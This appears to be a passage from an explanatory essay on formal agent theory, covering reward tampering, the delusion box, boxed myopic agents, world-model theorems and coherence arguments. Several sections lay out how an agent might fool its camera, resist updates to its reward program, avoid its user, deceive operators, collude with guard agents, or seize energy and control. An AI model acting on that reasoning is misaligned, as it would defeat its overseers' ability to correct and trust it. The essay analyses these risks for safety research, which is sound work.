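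Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, apply similar reasoning to AIXI. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a particular computer. Because this hypothesis is true, they expect it to dominate AIXI's beliefs. But ordinary experience doesn't favour it over the hypothesis that reward depends on the work the key press is meant to reward. AIXI would first have to do something for which the two hypotheses predict different rewards, and with an unlucky prior it might never do so.

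### An experiment with a photograph

Suppose the robot earns 0.65 on every trip and gives the camera hypothesis a probability $p$. It can spend one trip's time holding a photograph of a promptly delivered parcel in front of the camera. If the parcel hypothesis is true, the robot gets 0 and goes back to work. If the camera hypothesis is true, it gets 1 and can keep the photograph there for all its remaining trips. With $T$ trips left, no discounting and no interference from the owner, the two plans are worth

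$$V_{\text{test}} = pT + (1-p)\times 0.65\,(T-1) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{work}} = 0.65\,T$$

The experiment is worth more when $T$ exceeds about $1.86\,(1-p)/p$:

| Probability of the camera hypothesis | Trips needed to justify the experiment |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 184 |
| 0.001 | 1,856 |
| One in a billion | About 1.9 billion |

With $p = 0.01$ and 1,000 trips left, the experiment is worth 652.86 and working is worth 650. The robot assigns a 99% probability to the photograph earning nothing. But the photograph will earn 1, because the program computes the reward from the picture, and the robot will then assign the parcel hypothesis a probability of zero.

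The same would happen with any other measuring device. If an experiment separates the signal from what it is meant to represent, the result will support the hypothesis that reward depends on the signal, because the agent's reward is whatever signal it receives. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute an agent's belief that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people.

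One of the interviewers suggested that engineers could teach the agent otherwise by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the signal hypothesis would need only a small amendment: reward follows the camera unless somebody presses the button. He thought enough such measures might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and he wanted researchers to find out whether that could work.

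### From the photograph to a contest for energy

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is rewarded for human smiles and glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera. The agent would still think clearly, unlike a heroin addict, and might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

Once an agent receives the maximum reward, it can gain more only by making that reward last. Cohen's example is an agent that can raise its probability of receiving maximal reward for a million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. If it received one reward per second and failure meant losing everything, the improvement would add about 28 million rewards on average. The agent would therefore build a defence against comets if it could. Unlike people, it would treat the energy used as a drawback only if using it lowered future reward.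 People need some of the same energy to grow food, and Cohen expects the agent to outcompete them for it.

Editing the memory cell that stores the reward would be easier than taking over the world. But Cohen points out that somebody could still switch the computer off, so an agent with a long horizon would need to secure the computer as well. He also doubts that people could use other advanced agents as guards. If the guards also wanted to control their rewards, the guarded agent could offer to maximise their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument assumes that the guards have the same weakness, so it would not apply to guards that cared only about the current hour.

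### The delusion box

An earlier formal argument dates from 2011. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a device that can change observations before they reach the agent. If the world produces observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where the agent chooses the program $d_t$ as part of its action. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they maximise:

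| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Early arrival at a goal defined by its observations | Produces the observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Produces an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses it rules out | Avoids constant use, because the box hides information |

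Let $P$ be the reward-seeking agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ its expected reward per step without using it. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward whenever no box existed. It follows that the agent will use the box, at the latest, when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is about 0.74 for a robot that earns 0.65 per trip. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already made the agent confident enough that the box exists. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also explain why the agent would look for one. Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking agent stays interested in the outside world, but it has no particular reason to deliver parcels.

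Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code. The reward-seeking agent can always set its reward to 1, so its reward could fall only if the program that sets it were changed.

### Tracing incentives in a diagram

A delusion box changes the reward's inputs, but an agent might also rewrite the program that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to distinguish these two kinds of tampering. These diagrams represent a decision problem as a network of arrows from causes to effects, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else.

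An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it leads to more reward. Influencing a part of the world can be such a goal only if that part lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. For the robot, let $A_1$ be its action, $S_2$ the state of the warehouse afterwards, $\Theta_2$ the reward program then in force, and $R_2$ the reward. Two paths lead to the reward:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

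The robot can affect its reward through the warehouse, by delivering a parcel, or through the program, by rewriting it. The owner wants it to use only the first path. A path in the diagram makes an instrumental goal possible but doesn't prove that the agent has one. For instance, if the program already gave the maximum reward in every state, the robot would gain nothing by rewriting it. A diagram can therefore show that an incentive is absent, but not that it is present.

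### Optimising the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to remove the path through the program in 2007, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation. The agent imagines possible futures and scores all of them with the reward program it has now. At time $k$, its objective changes from the sum on the left to the one on the right:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

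Suppose the robot has ten trips left and could instantly rewrite the program to give 1 for standing still. A standard agent values the rewrite at 10 and delivering parcels at 6.5. An agent that uses the current program scores standing still at 0, because no parcels arrive, so it keeps working.

This creates a new problem when the owner wants to change the program. If the robot expects its later self to follow the new program, it may try to prevent the update, because parcels delivered to a different bay would score nothing under the current program. If the robot instead plans as if the current program will govern all its later choices, even though it won't, it has no reason to resist the update.

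Everitt and colleagues illustrate these differences with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial program rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the program. The agent can also change the program by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Standard | Changes the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Current program, anticipates updates | Leaves the program alone but avoids the user |
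| Current program, ignores updates | Neither changes the program nor avoids the user |

An agent that ignores updates may leave itself unable to achieve its next objective, because it never prepares for one. The proof that it has no incentive to influence the program also assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If another robot could read the program, for example, the agent might have an incentive to change it to win that robot's cooperation.

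The robot can still use the photograph, which leaves the program intact but gives it false input. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy for this builds on Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations. A robot that has just covered the camera still believes that the shelf is empty, so it would get 0. For this remedy to work, the beliefs must represent the shelf, and the reward function must be able to interpret them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) works through an example of such an agent that doesn't delude itself, but concedes that the designer's specification might match several variables in the learned model, or none. A goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's model contains something recognisable as John Smith and his health.

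Both remedies avoid Cohen's ambiguity by having the designer supply a reward function that the agent can apply to imagined futures, so the agent doesn't have to infer its goal from the numbers it receives. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that infer the intended reward from what people say and do. For these agents, the designer has to supply a rule for how people's feedback depends on what they want, because an agent that never observes the intended reward can't learn that rule from data. The agent may misread feedback it has manipulated if the rule doesn't account for the manipulation.

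### Would an agent care about the signal?

Some critics think the argument misdescribes reinforcement learning. Alex Turner argued in an essay that trained agents do not aim at reward. Training uses reward to select or adjust a policy, and the resulting agent need not pursue reward. When interviewers raised the essay with Cohen, one compared this to breeding from the best dog in a litter of ten, without any of the dogs learning that a selection is taking place.

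Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of video games. To do well in each new game, the agent has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. He also asked whether an agent that wasn't trying to collect reward could still collect far more of it than any person. If someone says that a chess program "just wants to win", Cohen would say it is convinced that reward comes from winning, and he considers the two descriptions equivalent.

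In a public online exchange, a critic granted that an advanced agent would work out where its reward comes from, but denied that it would therefore pursue that reward. The critic gave the example of a monk who may realise that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but refuse them because he knows they would change what he cares about. Cohen answered that the analysis doesn't depend on an agent's ultimate motives. He said that if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, one could predict his arrest without knowing why he went. The critic replied that a player who doesn't want points from cheating behaves differently from one who maximises the score.

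The critic seems right that motives matter here, because the two players behave alike only until cheating becomes possible, and the photograph makes it possible. But the reply doesn't explain where the honest player's preference comes from. Honest play and score-maximising earned the same rewards in the past, so those rewards can't have favoured one over the other. In Cohen's terms, the honest player has a strong built-in bias towards the parcel hypothesis. Whether training gives agents, including language models, such a bias is an empirical question.

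The interviewers also raised human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced many who don't care about having any. Cohen attributes this to evolution being slow, because it could test a trait only on real people. Evolution hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a good world model can train a policy on situations that have never occurred. This difference weakens the comparison as evidence against his view, but it doesn't show that better training algorithms would produce an agent that wants the signal.

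### The price of getting caught

The photograph experiment seemed to put little reward at risk because nobody was watching. With $p = 0.01$ and 1,000 trips left, its advantage was less than three rewards, while the robot would lose about 650 if it were switched off. The experiment is therefore not worth running if the chance that the owner notices and switches the robot off is more than about 0.44%.

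Cohen accepts much of this objection. He thinks an agent that did anything recognisably bad without taking over the world would lose its future reward, so a long-term planner would avoid it. His argument therefore depends on the agent finding an experiment that people don't notice or don't mind, and then securing the signal before they can respond. He expects a brilliant agent to find experiments that risk little reward. But one interviewer observed that large, capable groups have tried to take over the world and failed. The assumption that an agent could succeed is harder to defend than the assumption that it could find such experiments. Even so, this deterrence works only while people can detect tampering and stop it. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep working as agents become more capable.

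An agent can also have its own reasons not to experiment. The pessimistic agents described earlier hand control to a mentor when a new plan looks dangerous, so they would probably not be the first to cover a camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss such risk aversion along with imitating people, inferring goals from human behaviour, and quantilisation, which limits how hard an agent optimises.

### Short horizons and a sealed room

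The argument also assumes that the agent cares about the distant future. With only 20 trips left, the robot would need to give the camera hypothesis a probability above about 8.5% for the experiment to be worthwhile. Researchers call an agent myopic if it cares only about its next few rewards.

Myopia doesn't prevent tampering altogether. Once the robot knows that the photograph works, it will prefer a reward of 1 to 0.65 even on its last trip. A short horizon mainly removes the reason for a long effort to secure the signal, and the designer must ensure that the horizon stays short. Cohen gives the example of an agent that maximises its reward until a clock runs out after an hour. If the agent needed an hour and a half to break the clock, a limit slightly longer than that would give it time to do so and keep collecting reward.

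*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with physical isolation in a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0 reward. The agent maximises reward only for the current episode. Anything it persuades the operator to do outside happens after those rewards are final, so gaining power outside can't increase them. In the more familiar thought experiment about an AI in a box, the AI talks to somebody outside, who can act on its behalf while it is still collecting reward.

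BoMAI can still learn from all its previous episodes. Like the Mentee agent described earlier, it explores by deferring to a human mentor, though BoMAI defers for a whole episode at a time. It is similarly guaranteed to eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor.

Isolating the room does not guarantee safety, because the agent must also believe that outside events can't affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues describe a version of the camera hypothesis that an agent could still believe inside the isolated room, in which its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. This hypothesis fits all past data as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believes it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory.

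BoMAI's prior is meant to exclude such hypotheses by penalising memory use. A world model that uses $\ell$ cells of memory to predict an episode's events gets a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The model can update its representation of the outside world between episodes without this penalty. Tracking how the agent's actions affect the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so the prior favours models in which the outside world stays fixed during an episode.

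A model is "benign" if, within it, the agent's actions can't affect the current episode's rewards by way of the outside world. The safety theorem says that the probability of BoMAI eventually using only benign models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. Cohen and colleagues support this assumption indirectly with their finding that successful programs on a public reinforcement-learning leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. The finding supports the idea that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but it is weak evidence about the models in a far more capable agent.

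The theorem doesn't give a safe value of $\beta$ or a time by which the agent becomes safe. A smaller $\beta$ also penalises the true model more heavily. If that model needs 1,000 cells, its memory factor is about $10^{-301}$ at $\beta = 0.5$ and $10^{-2000}$ at $\beta = 0.01$, so the agent may need far more evidence to prefer it over simpler false ones. Like AIXI, BoMAI is far beyond what any computer could run.

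Even if a practical version of BoMAI existed, people could use only what the operator understood and took out of the room. BoMAI gets reward for convincing the operator, even if its answers are wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider such deception tolerable because people could discover the errors and adjust the system without risking a catastrophe. They suggest, for instance, that a team of operators could ask BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its proposal. BoMAI might produce a plan for running a warehouse, but it couldn't control the robots there, because their actions would affect the outside world before the episode ended.

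## Whether capable agents must contain a model of the world

AIXI has a model that predicts what follows each action because Hutter built one into its definition. The Q-learner in the corridor and AIQI had no such model. If agents could become capable at many tasks without a world model, a theory based on beliefs and predictions might not describe the systems that companies train. Theorists have therefore tried to prove that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must contain a world model, whether or not its designers gave it one.

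### Robots without maps

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that the ability to manipulate symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the "deliberative" agents based on this idea, which reason about a symbolic representation of their surroundings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected this approach in *Intelligence without representation* (1991), arguing that the world is its own best model, since a robot can look at its surroundings again instead of consulting a stored description. His subsumption architecture stacks simple behaviours in layers, and *Introduction to Multi-Agent Simulation* (2008) explains that each layer implements a particular goal. A warehouse robot of this kind might use one layer to avoid obstacles and another to head for the loading bay, without storing a map.

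Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an early attempt to prove the opposite view with their 1970 "good regulator theorem". People often summarise it as showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as orderly as possible must have a deterministic policy. A policy can be deterministic without modelling anything, for example if it takes the same action in every state.

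### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that take a goal as input. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these, and its depth $n$ is the number of items on the list. An either-or goal lets the agent choose which of several lists to complete. The failure rate $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth $n$, it must satisfy

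$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

For example, if the best policy achieves a goal 50% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

Suppose an evaluator wants to find out how often the warehouse robot gets through the short corridor on a damp floor, where the true probability is 0.6. The evaluator gives the robot a goal with two options. It can press a left button and then get through on at most $r$ of its next ten trips, or press a right button and then get through on more than $r$. The robot can't influence how many trips succeed, so it should choose the more probable option. With $r = 5$, the left and right options have probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63, so it should press the right button. With $r = 6$, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it should press the left one. If an optimal robot switches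 at this point, its chance of getting through must be between about 0.55 and 0.65. The evaluator can work this out from which button the robot would press first for each $r$, without watching any trips.

A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ would have to switch at the same point, because choosing an option with probability 0.37 over one with 0.63 would break its guarantee. With $\delta = 0.5$ it could make that mistake, so its choices would give a less precise estimate. More trips improve the estimate, because the share of successes is then less likely to be far from the true probability. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

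$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. Even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 501. The proof uses only about $n$ either-or goals for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every possible goal.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at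 most 0.04.

A myopic agent, which cares only about the result of its next action, doesn't need a world model. If a robot chooses the short corridor for a single trip, its choice shows that this route is more likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals puts no useful limits on any transition probability.

### Weaker assumptions about the agent

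*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two opposite options succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. When $\delta$ is below 1/2, the error still falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.12 with goals that involve 50 trials.

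Cifuentes also found a simpler set of goals for deterministic agents, in which the evaluator asks whether the robot would rather aim for a run of successes or a run of failures. Suppose an optimal robot on a dry floor prefers 21 successes in a row to one failure, but prefers one failure to 22 successes in a row. Its chance of getting through must then be between about 0.897 and 0.901.

The extension to partial observation is more surprising, because it holds even if every place looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make every attempt a goal requires, and it only has to choose well at the first step. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without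 knowing anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies bets about future observations, which are closer to what a real agent can check. After one successful trip, the corridor robot's chance of getting through next time is 0.75, and after one failure it is 0.375, although the corridor looks the same. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish these two histories, it will make the same bet after both and be wrong after one of them. Nayebi proves that an agent with a low average failure rate on such bets must remember the differences between histories that matter for the bets. Even-odds bets show only which outcome is more likely, since a robot should bet on success at both 0.75 and 0.9. To recover the probability itself, the evaluator has to offer different alternatives to betting on success,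 such as a lottery ticket that wins 80% of the time.

For fully observed environments, Nayebi also replaces the guarantee for every goal with an average over the test goals. This is closer to what benchmarks measure, and it helps explain why the method worked on agents that failed at some goals. But part of the remaining error is proportional to the average failure rate, so deeper goals alone don't remove it.

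Few real agents could meet the original guarantee at every depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any failure rate below 1, a deterministic policy that uses only the current state and is not optimal will exceed that rate on some deep enough goal. A goal can require the agent to repeat its weakest step many times. If the agent's chance of success at each attempt is 90% of the best possible, its chance of succeeding 50 times in a row is about 0.5% of the best possible.

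Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 51, their bound on the error is about 0.04 instead of 0.11. However, their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can only confirm that an agent knows something the evaluator already knows, such as how often a login page works.

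### Agents trained for one goal or a few

All these results require an agent that can pursue many goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an optimal policy for a single reward function reveals about the environment. If all environments with $n$ states and $m$ actions are equally likely beforehand, the policy provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the real one. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to specify the best action in each state, while the environment has 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent that is excellent at one task may therefore contain very little of a world model.

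Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that adding a few goals can greatly increase what a model-free agent's action-values reveal about its environment. In a maze with one exit, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the values don't show which of them an action leads to. Values for a second exit may distinguish the squares. Letcher and colleagues search for the transition model that makes the agent's action-values satisfy the Bellman equation. They need access to the action-values and reward functions, whereas Richens and colleagues need only the agent's choices.

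Letcher and colleagues extracted an accurate model from an agent that controlled a simulated arm, using only four goals. The agent had trained only on reaching positions, but new policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal at reaching chosen speeds. The agent's values therefore contained information that was useful for a kind of goal it had never trained on. In a small grid world, one goal was enough to extract the model when moves were deterministic, but a version with random teleporting required 20.

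### Knowing what causes what

An agent may also have to cope with changes in its environment. Suppose a wet floor turns on a warning light at the entrance to the corridor. From its records, the robot can tell that the light and the wet floor occur together, but not which one causes the other. If someone jams the switch so that the light is always on, the robot should stop relying on the light. To work this out in advance, it has to know that the wet floor turns on the light.

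Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their theorem concerns an agent that learns which change has occurred in its environment and then chooses a policy. If its policies are optimal after every change in a large set, then for almost all problems of this kind, one can reconstruct from those policies the complete causal network of the variables that affect its success. If the policies are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall.

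This theorem covers decisions that do not affect the environment, such as diagnosing a fault. It does not cover mopping a floor before crossing it, which changes the environment. The 2025 theorem covers such actions but assumes the environment's rules stay the same. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. If the floor and the light change within the same step, the transition probabilities alone generally can't show which caused the other.

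### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. The policy could be a huge table that lists the best first action for every goal in every state. An evaluator could extract the transition probabilities from the table, although the table makes no predictions and compares no plans. Such a table would be far too large to build, so a real agent probably computes its choices from something more compact. What that is remains an open question, part of what Harwood and colleagues call the "agent-like structure problem".

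A stronger conjecture is that any system that reliably steers distant parts of the world towards a narrow set of outcomes very probably contains a distinct world model and a distinct search process. Some possible designs make this doubtful. For example, a planner could guess what the world is like, improve its plan slightly for that guess, discard the guess and repeat with another. After many rounds, the plan would suit the whole range of guesses, but the planner would never have stored its overall beliefs.

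Selection raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the warehouse owner replaces the robots every night with slightly altered copies of the day's best performers. The fleet gets better at deliveries although no robot plans anything. If the owner instead trained a program to predict how well each design would work, and used it to search for the best one, the fleet would probably improve faster, and the model and the search would be easy to identify. Pressure for efficiency may therefore favour having a separate model and search, but nobody has proved that it must.

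The answer matters for safety because engineers could inspect or restrict a planner more easily if it were a separate part. Richens and colleagues suggest that even without this separation, people could extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans in areas people don't understand. If an agent is close to optimal according to its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, even if they are wrong. But the method is not guaranteed to work if the agent deliberately does badly on the test goals.

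The guarantee is also weak for rare accidents. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, then at depth 501 and $\delta = 0.1$ the error can be as large as 0.0021, about twice the probability. Permanent accidents violate the theorem's assumptions. A robot that falls into the stairwell can't return for another trial, so the either-or goals no longer isolate a single probability. The finite set of recurring states is also an idealisation. In the general history-based setting, no history occurs twice, so an evaluator couldn't ask about repeated trials from the same one.

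Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This seriously challenges the hope that agents can do without learning how the world works, but it doesn't fully refute Brooks. He objected to explicit representations, and Harwood and colleagues note that his argument leaves room for implicit ones. The either-or goals also take away his robots' main advantage, the ability to look at the results of an action and correct course, because the agent has to commit itself with its first action. Harwood and colleagues consider this class of goals unnatural. In many everyday tasks a robot can try something, look again and adjust, so it may need to predict much less.

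### World models in robots

Many robotics researchers now build predictive models explicitly. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), these researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for anything from a simulator to a video generator. Some of these models predict the next camera image, while others compress the image first and predict how the compressed version will change. A robot can use such a model to compare actions before it moves, or to practise in simulation.

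Newer "world-action models" learn to predict actions and observations together. In the notation used earlier, with $g$ for the task, the joint prediction can be written as

$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h, a_t)$$

where $h$ is the history so far. The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model, so one network can learn both. Zhu suggests that language models may acquire both in a similar way, because their training text describes what people do and what happens next. Such a network may also inherit the self-delusion problem described earlier.

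Many humanoid robots divide the work between two AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). One writes a high-level plan, and the other, a vision-language-action model, turns the plan into motor commands. Vision-language-action models combine image recognition, language processing and control of movement, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 and said it could automate chores with hundreds of steps. According to The Decoder, the company also said Gemini Robotics 2 could control robots ranging from tabletop arms to full-body humanoids. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that the system could adapt to a new robot in a few hours, but was still slow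 and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

Several parts of the formal model are easy to find in such robots. Camera images are observations, motor commands are actions, and the trained networks carry out a policy. The goal is usually an instruction in words, so it is more like a target condition than a stream of rewards. In the two-model design, planning is a separate step. Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* also lists success detection among its reasoning model's abilities, which corresponds to checking whether the target condition holds. Beliefs are harder to find, because these designs have no obvious counterpart to the list of probabilities that a Bayes filter updates. A world model is a visible part only if the designers trained a network to predict what follows each action. Otherwise, researchers have to infer it from behaviour or from the network's internal activity.

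Success at long chores is not enough to support that inference. A chore with hundreds of steps is deep enough for the theorem, but it is only one goal. A better test would give a robot many long instructions, including some that require it to judge, before it starts, which of several alternatives is most likely to succeed.

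## Whether trained systems pursue goals, and which ones

A robot that completes long chores on instruction may have no aim beyond the next instruction, or training may have given it an aim its designers never intended, such as making the camera show a full shelf instead of filling the shelf. Some theorists have argued that any sufficiently capable system will act as if it had a goal. Others have tried to measure goal-directedness in particular systems, including language models since 2025.

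### The argument from coherence

Suppose the warehouse robot prefers charging bay A to bay B, B to C, and C to A, and will use a unit of battery to move to a bay it prefers. Starting at C, it moves to B, then to A, then back to C. It has used three units of battery to end up where it started, so it would have done better by staying still. Decision theorists call such a plan a dominated strategy, which Rohin Shah defines in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* as one for which some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation.

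According to coherence arguments, an agent can avoid dominated strategies only by choosing as if it maximised expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves part of this for agents whose preferences obey its four axioms, but it doesn't specify what the utility function is about or how the agent makes its choices. To apply the result to AI, people add that a very capable system would correct obvious losses, so it will end up looking like a utility maximiser. They conclude that advanced AI will tend to do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, as Grace (2021) describes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

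Shah replies that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence excludes nothing. For example, a robot that spins on the spot forever acts optimally under a function that gives 1 to the history in which it spins and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for the circular trips between charging bays. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this reasoning is technically sound, but objects that it overlooks a real connection between coherence and goals.

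The connection appears once the utility function is restricted. If utility may depend only on battery charge and on which bay the robot occupies, and more charge is always better, no such function makes the circular trips optimal. Knowing what the robot would do in situations it never met also helps, because the function must then fit those choices too. But the restriction needs a justification that the theorem doesn't provide. Grace defends a weaker conclusion, that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. For instance, an agent that already cares about its battery has a reason to stop making circular trips once it notices them. This could make a system's existing goals more consistent, but it doesn't explain how a system without goals would get one.

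In the AI Alignment Forum essay *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley and a co-author argue that the theorems usually cited as coherence theorems show what follows if an agent obeys their axioms, but not that an agent which breaks an axiom must pursue a dominated strategy. Their main example is the completeness axiom, which requires the agent to be able to compare any two outcomes.

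Suppose the robot prefers a full battery to one at 90% but can't compare either with a spare wheel. It might swap the full battery for the wheel and then the wheel for the 90% battery, which leaves it worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Its preferences are still incomplete under this rule, so no single utility function represents them.

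Both replies seem right about what the mathematics proves. A capable system may still be strongly goal-directed, but the reason would have to be how people train it and what they train it to do.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical test for goals: treat something as having beliefs and desires if doing so helps to predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A "device" follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as turning right at a wall. An "agent" takes the actions that best serve some utility function, apart from occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system with history $h$ is an agent:

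$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}(h)}{M_{\text{agent}}(h) + M_{\text{device}}(h)}$$

Each $M$ is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the agents or all the devices under consideration.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the cell in front of them and their last move, while each agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the likelihoods in their paper.

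| Behaviour | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | About 270 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to a balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect one, because it is longer and the balloon is hard to reach by accident. In another run, the object headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The agent explanation did much better than the device explanation if the agents could change goals, but worse if they couldn't.

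An agent in this sense needn't plan. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

Whether a system is classed as an agent or a device depends on the observer's prior. If every program counts as a possible device, one of those programs is a planner with a goal written into it, so the agent explanation can be favoured by only a limited margin. If the prior penalises devices for running time but doesn't penalise agents for time spent planning, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for agents to compensate.

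### How well a goal predicts behaviour

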